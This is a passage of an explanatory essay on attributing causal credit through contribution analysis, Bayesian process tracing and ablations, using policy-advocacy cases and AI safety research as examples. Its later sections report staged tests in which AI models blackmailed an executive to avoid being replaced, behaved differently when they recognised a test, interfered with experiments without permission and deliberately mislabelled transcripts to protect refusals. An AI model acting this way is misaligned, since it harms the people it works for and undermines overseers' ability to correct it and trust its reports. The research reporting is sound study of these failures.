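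Befani and Mayne list several reasons an evaluation may have no control group. Evaluators often arrive after a programme has started, withholding the programme from some people can be unethical, and the programme may cover the whole population. The last problem applies to a published AI safety test, because every developer can read it on the day it appears.

The method starts from a *theory of change*, the stated steps and assumptions by which an activity is supposed to produce an outcome. A training course, for example, has to reach people, teach them something and change what they do before anyone benefits. Each step depends on assumptions and might have been caused by something other than the course. The evaluator produces a *contribution claim*, a testable statement that a contributor helped to bring about an outcome, and how. Helping here means being an essential part of one set of causes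 that together were sufficient for the outcome, as in Mackie's account.

### Six steps and four conditions

| Step | What the evaluator takes in | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the question | The outcome, the expected contribution and other likely causes | A specific causal question, and the confidence its answer needs |
| 2. Develop the theory of change | Programme documents, interviews and earlier research | A chain of steps with assumptions, risks and other influences |
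| 3. Gather existing evidence | Past evaluations, monitoring data and related research | A first judgement of how likely each link and each rival influence is |
| 4. Assemble the claim | The theory and the evidence so far | A draft contribution claim and a list of its weak points |
| 5. Seek new evidence | Interviews, records and data on the weak points | Findings for and against the claim and its rivals |
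| 6. Revise the claim | The old and new evidence together | A stronger, narrower or abandoned claim, or a return to step 5 |

Befani and Mayne give four conditions for concluding that a contributor made a difference:

- *Plausibility*: the theory of change is sound, fits earlier research and has the support of the main people involved.
- *Fidelity*: the contributor did what the theory describes.
- *A verified theory of change*: the expected steps occurred and the assumptions held.
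- *Other influences accounted for*: the evaluator has examined the other possible causes, and has either shown that they contributed little or included them in the explanation.

The last condition allows other causes to matter a great deal, so a contributor can meet all four conditions and still have done less than anyone else involved.

### Did the university's test lead to the repair?

In the invented example, the university group R published its test in March and the developer's team L released the repair in April. R's theory of change is that L's engineers ran the test, found the flaw and persuaded their managers to put the repair ahead of other work, after which harmful incidents fell. The rival explanation is that L had already planned the repair and the timing was a coincidence.

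The existing evidence in step 3 might be R's paper, L's release notes and a public letter from the government tester G. These show that the repair followed the test, which would be true under either story. So the draft claim in step 4 has a weak link between R's publication and L's decision. In step 5 the evaluator asks for L's work schedule and internal messages, and interviews the engineers and G's officials.

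Suppose the schedule shows that in January L had planned the repair for September, and that in March an engineer circulated R's test and asked to start the repair at once. Then each story is partly right, and the revised claim is that R helped to bring the repair forward by five months. G's letter is also part of the explanation, especially if the managers discussed it when they changed the date. If the January schedule had already set the repair for April, and nobody at L had opened the test before the repair was finished, R's claim would have failed, however good the test was.

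### A coalition for foreign aid reform

Campaigns to change policy are hard to evaluate because many groups press the same few officials at once. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues, uses American cases to give guidance on applying Mayne's steps to such campaigns. One case is the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that wanted to reform American foreign aid. The Hewlett Foundation commissioned a three-person team to evaluate MFAN's work from 2008 to 2016.

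The team examined four policy outcomes, including PPD-6, a directive on global development that President Obama signed in 2010. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (Kane and Levine, 2018) asks separately how, and how much, MFAN contributed to the issuing of the directive, to its content, and to the main changes that followed. Separating these questions was sensible because a coalition might supply half the wording of a directive that the president was going to sign anyway.

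Evaluators using this approach first gather evidence from the people closest to the campaign, then try to interview policymakers. Kane, Levine and colleagues explain in *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Potential Causal Linkages* that they also interview the advocates' allies and others who were trying to influence the same policy, and compare a timeline of the campaign's meetings, reports and media work with when the policy changed. Carlisle Levine, one of the team, names three kinds of rival explanation: other organisations' advocacy, outside events that created an opening, and policymakers acting on their own initiative. The third is an obvious possibility for PPD-6, because a new administration may have wanted to change aid policy without prompting.

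MFAN's co-chairs, Ingran, San Martin and Veillette (2017), summarised the results in *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy*. They reported that the main finding was that the coalition had helped to bring reform principles into the mainstream of the foreign aid debate. From extensive surveys and interviews, the evaluators also concluded that members achieved more together than they would have separately, that the focus on effectiveness united a divided aid community, and that work with Congress built support in both parties and led to reform-friendly wording in many bills. The evaluators criticised some missed opportunities, particularly over congressional directives and presidential initiatives that made aid less flexible.

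Some of these conclusions are easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can compare the wording of a bill with the coalition's earlier papers. The claim that members achieved more together is harder to check because it depends on what would have happened without the coalition, and a survey of members mostly shows that they believe it. The Hewlett Foundation had also supported MFAN for years, and *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, by RK Evaluation & Strategies, describes the evaluators as working in "close collaboration" with the coalition. This gave them good access to its members but made them more dependent on the members' version of events.

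Few other examples were available for comparison. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, December 2017) reported on 56 impact evaluations of advocacy. None used a theory of change to evaluate a campaign for a new policy. Those that used one dealt with attempts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups.

### Starting from the change

An evaluation that begins with one contributor tends to give that contributor too much credit. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (2026) addresses this problem, along with growing confusion about what counts as contribution analysis. The group had found that its own evaluators underused the method or used it inconsistently. It asks them to describe how the change happened before explaining what part the programme played.

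*Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) gives an example of working backwards from an outcome. Country A increases its funding for a cause, partly because a rival, Country B, had already increased its own. Country B, in turn, was about to host an important political event on the subject. The evaluator only then reaches the campaigners, one of whom had published articles supporting Country B as host. An evaluator who had started with the articles might have missed the rivalry between the two countries.

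For the chatbot, the evaluator would start with the fall in incidents and ask what changed at the developer. They might learn that a large customer had threatened to leave in February, which neither R nor G knew about.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group also wants people with different perspectives, particularly those the programme affects, to take part at every stage. It expects evaluators to repeat the steps and revise the theory of change as they learn more, until it explains what happened, rather than treat the first version as a hypothesis that the evidence will confirm or refute.

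### A theory that can fit anything

This freedom to revise is also the method's most serious weakness, because R already knows the outcome and can fit each new version to it. If L's engineers never opened R's test, R can say that the test influenced L through journalists. If no journalist wrote about it, R can say that it changed the climate of opinion in which L's managers made their decision.

An evaluator may revise a theory, but can't test the new version with the same evidence that suggested it. The evaluator has to go back to step 5 and look for something else that should be true if the new version is right, such as an email in which a manager mentions the press coverage.

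Practitioners have several ways to guard against their own bias. Nielsen and Lemire propose standards that would require evaluators to justify which links they test and to test the main rival explanations openly. They also recommend a table that lists every source of evidence on each link, whether it confirms or refutes the link, and how strong it is. Hopkins suggests that team members take turns as "bias detector" and challenge their colleagues. These measures make it easier to notice when someone is defending a favourite theory against the evidence, but none of them specifies when the evaluator must give it up. Writing down in step 2 what evidence would defeat the claim would help. For R, that evidence could be a schedule from January that already set the repair for April.

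A reader of Kane and colleagues' article raised a different objection, that there are too many rival explanations to test. A programme with six outputs and six outcomes has 36 possible links, and any of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) combinations of those links could be the true explanation. Levine replied that the team treats a campaign's briefings, meetings and public events as one package and asks what the package contributed. That makes the task manageable, but campaigners then learn less about which of their activities were worth the effort.

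Hopkins writes that evaluators rarely have enough money to examine more than a handful of rival explanations in any depth. When she asked an audience at a 2019 evaluation conference whether they had managed to carry out all six steps fully and in order, nobody raised a hand. She often prefers to describe her own work as "drawing on" contribution analysis. An organisation that cites a contribution analysis in its favour should therefore be able to name the rival explanations that its evaluators investigated.

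### How much did it help?

*Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that most contribution analyses don't quantify a programme's share of the result, although funders of evaluations often want to know it. When asked for this figure, Mayne usually replied that the question needed rephrasing. A campaigner who wants to improve next year's campaign learns more from an account of what worked than from a percentage. Still, Mayne and Ton went on to explore "contribution scores", which rank the causes of an outcome by importance.

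A ranking wouldn't be enough for a funder who has to choose between two grants, because R may rank above G when both did little. However, the evidence from a contribution analysis can feed into a calculation of the counterfactual contribution. In the invented example, there would be 40 more incidents a month without R. If L's planned September repair would have closed that gap, R's contribution is

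40 × 5 = 200 incidents avoided

The five months come from L's schedule, which the evaluator found while testing the rival explanation. The figure of 40 still has to come from another source.

### Witnesses with something to gain

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who want credit. Befani and Mayne explain that praise from someone with a stake in a project is weak evidence, because that person would probably call the project a success whether or not it was one. If R's researchers say that their test was decisive, the evaluator has learned very little. Process tracing, the subject of the next section, expresses this with probabilities.

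Self-interest can also lead people to deny an influence. Hopkins notes that some decision-makers hate to credit outsiders. In one of Levine's cases, a policymaker said he knew nothing about a children's march that was part of the campaign. The evaluators thought he had a reason not to admit its influence, and compared his answer with what other informed people told them. They may well have been right, but if an evaluator believes every policymaker who confirms an influence and explains away every denial, no interview can count against the claim.

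The usual remedy is to compare sources with different interests and check them against documents. The UK Evaluation Society's *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) give eight criteria for judging how well evidence supports a causal claim about a single case. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. An engineer at L who admits that the team missed the flaw until R's test appeared is a much better witness for R than R's own director. Ten interviews with R's partners may be little better than one if all ten partners heard the story from R.

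Sometimes evaluators can't interview the most important witness. Hopkins's team couldn't interview a German member of parliament during long coalition talks, so it softened some of its findings. Levine describes another case in which the evaluators couldn't reach the policymaker and their other sources disagreed. The evaluators published their analysis but said they could make no firm statement about how the campaign had contributed.

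Evaluators also have their own interests. Levine's team wrote up the case of the children's march carefully to avoid jeopardising future advocacy. In another evaluation, they first decided not to publicise the findings, and later released them only after a careful review. An evaluator who needs an AI company's permission to read its internal messages has a similar reason to be tactful about what the company did before anyone put pressure on it.

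## Process tracing: weighing evidence about one case

Contribution analysis helps an evaluator find the weak links in a causal story, but it lacks the rule that *process tracing* provides for how much a particular email or interview should count. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates the *sensitivity*, the probability of finding it if the causal claim is true, and the *type I error*, the probability of finding it if the claim is false. The more the two differ, the more the evidence should change the evaluator's mind. Political scientists have long used the method to explain single events, such as the outbreak of the First World War, for which a control group is impossible.

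### The four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four tests. *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) defines them by their sensitivity and type I error. The examples below concern the claim that the university group R's test led the developer's team L to repair its chatbot.

| Test | Sensitivity | Type I error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Low or middling | Middling or high | R's researchers and L's engineers attended the same conference |
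| Hoop | High | Middling or high | R's test was online before L began the repair |
| Smoking gun | Low or middling | Low | A ticket in L's work-tracking system cites the test |
| Doubly decisive | High | Low | A complete record of L's decision names the test as the reason |

Failing a hoop test seriously weakens a claim, but passing one proves little, since L could have started work after R published for any number of reasons. A smoking gun, such as a ticket that cites the test, strongly supports a claim because it would be hard to explain if the test had played no part. A missing ticket means little, because engineers don't always write down their reasons. Befani calls a missing smoking gun absence of evidence and a failed hoop test evidence of absence.

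People who want a claim to be true tend to look for smoking guns and neglect hoop tests. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) recommends searching equally hard for both, so that a claim doesn't survive merely because nobody tried to refute it.

### Updating confidence in R's claim

Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a new level of confidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

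odds after the evidence = odds before × (sensitivity / type I error)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the evaluator looks for the evidence and doesn't find it, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − type I error).

Suppose that, before seeing any of L's records, the evaluator gives R's claim a probability of 0.30. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The evaluator then finds a dated internal ticket that cites the test, and judges that such a ticket had a 0.40 chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, so the odds rise to about 3.43. The new probability is 3.43 / 4.43, or about 0.77.

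The table compares the ticket with two other possible findings, each starting again from 0.30:

| Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated internal ticket citing the test | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Public thanks from the developer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 0.33 |
| No sign that the test reached the developer before work began | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

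Public thanks are weak evidence because a company would probably thank outside researchers out of courtesy anyway. Silence would be more informative. It has a probability of 0.10 if the hypothesis is true and 0.20 if it is false, so it would lower confidence in the hypothesis to 0.18.

The last finding is a failed hoop test. It nearly rules out the claim, but only if the evaluator saw all the relevant records. *Qualitative Methods*, a guide to policy evaluation, advises evaluators who don't find the traces they expected to ask whether they had full access and whether their sources were hiding something. If L handed over only some of its messages, the evaluator might have a 0.50 chance of finding nothing when the claim is true and a 0.75 chance when it is false. Confidence would then fall only to 0.22.

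Once an evaluator has a likelihood ratio, the name of the test adds little. Befani gives the example of an organisation that shared confidential drafts with an institution whose policy it hoped to influence. She puts the sensitivity at 0.70 and the type I error at 0.15, a ratio of 4.7, and classes the evidence as a straw in the wind. The political scientist Andrew Bennett used 0.20 and 0.05 to illustrate a smoking gun, a ratio of only 4. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider Bennett's example too weak to be a smoking gun and would drop all four labels. The labels are still useful for planning a search, because they remind the evaluator to look for evidence that could refute the claim.

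People often change their minds too little in response to evidence, and calculating can also correct this error. Befani describes an experiment in which people drew 12 balls from a bag without knowing whether it held mostly red balls. Those who drew eight red and four blue put the chance that the bag was mostly red at 0.7 on average, but the correct answer was 0.97.

### A health campaign in Ghana

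In March 2011, Oxfam and several Ghanaian organisations published a report that called for free, tax-funded health care for everyone in Ghana and criticised the national health insurance scheme. The scheme's managers and the World Bank had said that it covered two thirds of the population. The campaigners put the figure at less than a fifth, according to *Oxfam warns countries not to copy Ghana's "flawed" health insurance scheme* (Moszynski, 2011). The National Health Insurance Authority attacked the report, and Oxfam (2011) published a reply just over two weeks after the launch.

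Gavin Stedman-Bryce's *Effectiveness Review* (2013) used process tracing to evaluate the campaign. Barbara Befani and Stedman-Bryce later reworked the case in an article to demonstrate Bayesian updating. They named their version of the method Contribution Tracing. BetterEvaluation summarises the article in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*.

The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) uses the narrow claim that the authority changed its method of counting active members because of pressure from the campaign. This is much less than free health care for all, but evidence can count against it. For example, a plan for the same change dated before March 2011 would have been very damaging. A broader claim that the campaign "influenced health policy" would have been almost impossible to refute, because some official had surely read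 the report.

The evaluation also covered the claim that the campaign had made organisations better at working together. This claim would fail the hoop test if they had already been doing a lot of joint advocacy, because the campaign could hardly take credit for starting it. The evidence suggested that there had been little coordinated advocacy for free health care before the report came out, so the claim passed.

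For the claim about counting members, an obvious check is whether the authority's formula matched the campaign's proposal. A match would be stronger evidence if the formula were distinctive. Befani gives figures for a similar comparison, between an organisation's publication and the policy it may have influenced. Broad agreement has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a type I error of 0.50, while large amounts of identical text have 0.50 and 0.05. Starting from a confidence of 0.30, broad agreement would raise it to 0.45 and identical text to 0.81. A match on a formula that any competent statistician would choose is like broad agreement, while a match that includes an odd feature of the campaign's proposal is more like identical text.

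The strongest evidence came from the government. At an international meeting in Geneva, Ghana's delegation called the report "very helpful" and said it had led them to revise their figures. The Centre for Development Impact treats this as a smoking gun because the authority had at first dismissed the report, so the delegation was unlikely to credit it unless it had made a difference.

That is a good argument, though a delegation at a meeting on universal health care also had a reason to appear open to criticism. Suppose the probability of such a statement was 0.20 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. The statement then raises confidence in the claim from 0.30 to 0.90. If diplomatic politeness makes the second probability 0.05, confidence rises only to 0.63. The delegation also spoke of revising figures, which an authority can do without changing how it calculates them. The Centre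 warns evaluators not to wait for evidence like this, since governments rarely link a change so clearly to one campaign.

### Faunalytics traces its own influence

Small organisations can use process tracing too. Faunalytics, a nonprofit that does research for animal advocates, tried it on its own work with free help from an outside specialist. In June 2024, Keyvan Mostafavi of the campaign group Anima International France told Faunalytics that its data had been crucial to Anima's decision to stop campaigning for institutions to serve less meat and campaign instead to end cages for laying hens. *Tracking Our Direct Impact* explains how Faunalytics tested this claim.

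Faunalytics compiled public figures into estimates of how long animals suffer to produce particular foods, such as an omelette or a battered fish fillet. Anima used these estimates to analyse French menus. Faunalytics tested the claim that its data had made this analysis feasible and the rival claim that Anima's own tools had done so.

The main claim passed three hoop tests. Faunalytics published the relevant data in 2023, before Anima built its model in 2024. Anima's blog post linked to the data. The numbers in Anima's spreadsheet matched the published ones to two decimal places, in cells that linked to the source.

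The strength of those cells as evidence depends on the claim. They are close to a smoking gun for the claim that Anima *used* the data, because it is hard to see how else the links could have got there. They are only a hoop test for the claim that the data made the analysis *feasible*, because Anima could have used the data for convenience.

For feasibility, Faunalytics relied mainly on an interview with Mostafavi, who said that without the data the evaluation would have been worse and "maybe I wouldn't have even done it". Faunalytics called this a smoking gun, which seems too generous. Mostafavi was guessing about something that hadn't happened, in a conversation with an organisation he had already praised. If a satisfied user would say this 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the statement only doubles the odds. Mostafavi's remark that the data had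 taken a lot of searching to find was better support, because it suggests that no easier source was available.

There was weak support for the rival claim. Anima had run its results through a second model, which adjusted for how intense the suffering was, but Mostafavi had done most of the work without special tools. Faunalytics concluded that both explanations could be partly true, which would mean they weren't really rivals. Asking whether Anima could have compiled the public figures itself would have been a harder test.

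Faunalytics reported that no evidence had counted against its main claim. This is encouraging, but an organisation studying its own influence may overlook such evidence or explain it away. Befani recommends suspicion when someone with a stake in a claim gives a low estimate of either the type I error (the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is false) or the sensitivity (the probability of finding it if the claim is true). A low type I error makes favourable evidence look stronger, and a low sensitivity makes missing evidence look harmless. Faunalytics gave no numerical probabilities, so readers have to judge from its descriptions whether it underestimated either one.

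### Invented precision

Fairfield and Charman regard Bayesian reasoning as the ideal for process tracing but doubt that putting numbers on it always helps. A physicist can use a theory and the known properties of an instrument to calculate how likely a reading is, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how likely an engineer is to cite a test in a ticket. A figure like 0.05 may therefore just be a guess that looks precise.

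Befani suggests that evaluators use verbal levels of confidence, each standing for a range of probabilities. On her scale, "high confidence" that evidence won't appear means a probability of 0.05 to 0.15 that it will, and "reasonable certainty" means 0.01 to 0.05. Suppose the sensitivity of L's ticket is between 0.30 and 0.50. If the evaluator had high confidence that no such ticket would exist if the claim were false, the updated confidence in the claim is between 0.46 and 0.81. With reasonable certainty, it is between 0.72 and 0.96.

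Fairfield and Charman object that a range only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. The example supports them, since the result depends heavily on which of two neighbouring phrases the evaluator picks. But every result is above the original 0.30, so the evaluator can be fairly sure that the ticket supports R's claim, but not how much.

They also disagree about how strong evidence has to be. Fairfield and Charman measure it in decibels and suggest treating 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, as decisive. Befani considers that far too strict, because by her calculation the 95% standard common in social statistics corresponds to a ratio of 19. Her comparison is loose, since a 95% confidence level isn't a 95% probability that a theory is true. L's ticket, with a ratio of 8, falls short of both standards.

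Fairfield and Charman see more value in numbers when people disagree, because numbers help locate the disagreement. Suppose R puts the ticket's type I error at 0.01 and L puts it at 0.20. R's confidence becomes 0.94 and L's 0.46. They now know they disagree about how often L's engineers cite an outside test for work they would have done anyway. They could sample old tickets for repairs L had planned in advance and count how many cite an outside test.

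### Evidence from the same source

An evaluator can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence, but each ratio must reflect how likely the new piece is *given the evidence already counted*. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a story that appeared in a newspaper months earlier. The informant may have got the story from the newspaper, so the two together are weaker evidence than they seem.

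Suppose that, after finding the ticket, the evaluator interviews an engineer who says that R's test prompted the repair. The engineer reread the ticket before the interview and would probably have repeated it whether or not it was true. Given the ticket, the probability of this statement might be 0.90 if the test did prompt the repair and 0.75 if it did not, a ratio of 1.2, which raises confidence only from 0.77 to 0.80. An evaluator who ignored the ticket's influence on the engineer might use probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15, a ratio of 4. Multiplying that by the ticket's ratio of 8 gives 32, which would raise confidence from the initial 0.30 to 0.93.

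To avoid counting the same story twice, Fairfield and Charman treat closely connected statements as one piece of evidence. In a study of a Chilean tax reform, they did this with interviews with the former president and a finance ministry official, because the two had probably discussed the reform with each other. Somebody still has to judge which sources are connected.

### Rivals that are too vague

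The type I error is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, but a claim can be false in many ways. Fairfield and Charman imagine that a suspect's glove turns up at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possible killer is a bitter former spouse who might have planted it.

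Their Chilean case shows how large the difference can be. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition accepted the 2005 reform because the president appealed publicly to fairness during an election campaign. Government informants said that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence about 1,000 times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under the theory that Chile's party system encouraged cooperation, since the system hadn't changed. But they judged it only about twice as likely as under the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, so no single type I error could describe both comparisons.

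R's claim might also have two rivals. Under the first, L had already planned the repair, and the chance of a ticket citing R's test is 0.025. Under the second, a large customer had threatened to leave and an engineer cited the test because it described the problem conveniently, and the chance is 0.20. If the evaluator first gives these rivals probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, the average type I error is 0.05, and the ticket raises the probability of R's claim to 0.77, as before. If the two probabilities are swapped, the average is 0.175, and the ticket raises the probability of R's claim to only 0.49.

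Naming the rivals solves this problem but creates another, because the customer's threat and R's test could both have mattered. Fairfield and Charman would list each mixture, such as "mostly the test" or "both about equally", as a separate hypothesis, but admit that the list soon becomes unmanageable. Befani and Mayne test each cause separately, and accept that a smoking gun for one may have no bearing on the others. Their approach can establish whether R helped, but not whether R mattered more than the customer.

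### Why a proven path may not have been needed

Even if we knew for certain how a repair came about, we wouldn't know whether it depended on R. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the environment and development institute IIED, notes that process tracing can explain how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the net effect.

Suppose a ticket in L's records proves that R's test prompted the repair in March. Suppose also that the government tester G had found the same flaw and was about to send L a letter that would have prompted the same repair a week later. L's engineers would have written the same ticket whether or not G had a letter ready, so the ticket's likelihood ratio for the claim that L *needed* R's test is 1, which leaves confidence in that claim unchanged. To test the claim, the evaluator needs G's drafts or L's work schedule.

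The same problem affects the Faunalytics case. Mostafavi said that, without the data, Anima might have made a cruder estimate from the weight of a chicken. Anima calculated that ending cages would do ten times as much good as its previous campaign. The difference is so large that Anima might have made the same decision without the data, unless it had abandoned the analysis altogether.

Nor does a confidence of 0.77 mean that R deserves 77% of the credit. It is the probability that R's test led to the repair, and an evaluator can combine it with an estimate of how much that mattered. If L would otherwise have made the repair five months later, at a cost of 40 extra incidents a month, R's expected contribution is

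0.77 × 40 × 5 = 154 incidents avoided

If G's letter would have led to the repair a week later, the expected contribution is only about 8 incidents, even though the evidence that R's test prompted the repair is equally strong.

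## Which training change made a model safer?

A developer can find out what one of its training methods did by training the model again without it. This is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one component of a system and measures the difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two basic designs. In leave-one-out, researchers remove one component from the full system to measure its counterfactual contribution. In add-one-in, they start with a basic system and add components one at a time, so each component's score depends on which ones were added before it.

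### Why separate effects may not add up

*Feature Engineering for Agents* (2025) reports a leave-one-out test of a system for monitoring machine-learning models. The full system was 88.3% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 20.5% without one component, 23.1% without another and 69.2% without a third. These losses add up to 152 percentage points, more than the full system's accuracy, because the components depend on one another.

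Researchers call this an *interaction*. For two components, A and B, *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation software, measures it as

interaction = result with both − result with A only − result with B only + result with neither

If the interaction is zero, the combined effect of A and B equals the sum of their separate effects. A positive interaction means that they achieve more together than that sum, and a negative one means that their effects overlap. In the invented example, if the developer's team L always takes part, the interaction between the university's test and the government's pressure is 100 − 80 − 60 + 20 = −20 incidents.

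Calculating the interaction between two changes requires results with neither change, with each alone, and with both. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that testing components one at a time can't reveal that two of them help only in combination. Testing every combination of four components takes 16 versions of the system, but a well-chosen eight can separate each component's own effect from the interactions between pairs.

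Random variation between training runs increases the number of runs an ablation needs. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which studies how to pay contributors according to ablations, estimates that detecting an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score would take 132 runs in its small training experiment. No developer will train a frontier model 132 times to assign credit, so most ablations use small models or short additional training.

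### Models that chose blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described tests that placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that the company is adopting a more global strategy, that an executive called Kyle plans to replace it that day, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Qwen3-235B in 9%.

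The researchers deliberately made blackmail look like the only way for the model to protect its goal, and they knew of no such case in real use. They also varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. Either one alone could lead to harmful behaviour, and the behaviour disappeared only when both were absent. Someone who had removed just the threat might have concluded that it didn't matter, a mistake that is possible whenever an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

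Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the problem mainly to a gap in safety training. Most of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to act with. Their main experiments on filling the gap were these (a token is a word or part of one):

| Starting model | Added training data | Misaligned behaviour before and after |
|---|---|---|
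| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the test | 22% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Similar transcripts in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% to 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 22% to about 1% |
| A base model, not yet trained as an assistant | Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% to 19% |

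Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should think and behave. The 22% figure is an average over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), while the 65% figure covers only blackmail, so the two are not comparable.

To produce transcripts with reasons, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, such as to be honest and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training on the answers. Since the AI behaved well in both sets of transcripts, they credit the reasoning for the fall from 15% to 3%. That is plausible, but the instructions may also have made the answers more open or deferential in other ways. The ablation measures the overall effect of the instructions, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of any such changes.

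The researchers also ran leave-one-out tests on the steps of the pipeline that produced the advice data. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Without the step that improved the users' questions, it was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call the rewriting of answers the most important step. But if they had left out the step that invented the dilemmas, there would have been no answers to rewrite, and the whole improvement would have disappeared.

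### What the perfect scores are worth

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work. Teaching models the reasons for good conduct may not account for all of these scores, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but no other released models, on scenarios resembling the test. In Anthropic's experiments, this kind of training lowered the blackmail rate without improving results on a separate automated assessment of many other kinds of misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with the methods that Kutasov and colleagues recommend.

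The earliest scores are also doubtful because the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an "almost perfect" rate of good behaviour on a wider set of such scenarios, but does not treat it as evidence of safety because the model often remarked that it was being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Recognising the test therefore probably explains part of Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, though 7% is far below the 79% that Sonnet 4 scored in 2025.

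Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in staged scenarios. They found models secretly altering an experiment, helping a founder hide a suspicious payment, mislabelling transcripts and coaching an employee to leak information. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of the experiment scenario. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly, without permission, in 13 of 20 runs.

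Claude models did worst at labelling. Researchers asked them whether another model had followed its operator's instructions, when that model had refused on ethical grounds. When told that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. The rate fell to 3.3% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence and changed nothing else. This clean ablation shows that the expected use of the label affected the model's answer.

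These findings rule out the claim that Anthropic's new training had solved agentic misalignment in general. They don't show how far the benefits extended, because Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios where recent models would fail and didn't run Claude Opus 4 in them for comparison. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents did not protect models against the wider misalignment that such exploitation can cause.

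### Dividing the credit

At least three things may deserve credit for the fall from 96% to zero: the evaluation that exposed the problem, the new training methods, and what Kutasov and colleagues call "more prosaic" improvements to training data, practice environments and rewards.

The evaluation gave the researchers a problem to work on and a way to compare solutions, though it couldn't change any model by itself. Anthropic's staff had already found the blackmail while assessing Claude 4 during training, so the company would have known about it without the later study of 16 models. The study contributed by showing that other developers had the same problem and giving them the code to test for it.

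Dividing the rest between the new methods and the prosaic changes would take four versions of the same model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they had these blackmail rates:

| Training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 96% |
| Prosaic changes only | 40% |
| New methods only | 10% |
| Both | 0% |

Leave-one-out gives the new methods 40 points and the prosaic changes 10, only 50 of the 96. Used alone, the new methods achieve 86 and the prosaic changes 56, a total of 142. The Shapley value gives them 63 and 33. Some overlap like this is likely in practice, because a blackmail rate can't fall below zero and either of two strong remedies could produce some of the same improvement.

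Anthropic has published only the equivalent of the first and last rows, and those come from different models, so greater capability could also explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues write that their findings were the basis for most of the changes to safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. This makes it likely that the new methods mattered a good deal, but it is a claim about the number of changes and doesn't show how much each one achieved. The experiments support the claim that the methods can greatly reduce this behaviour, but not any particular estimate of their share of the credit for the released models' scores.

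### Credit for a stage of training

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to behave as an assistant. The effect of one stage can depend heavily on the other. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20,000 chip-hours for each. When asked to choose between a good and a harmful action, the ordinary model chose the harmful one 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to pretraining reduced this to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%.

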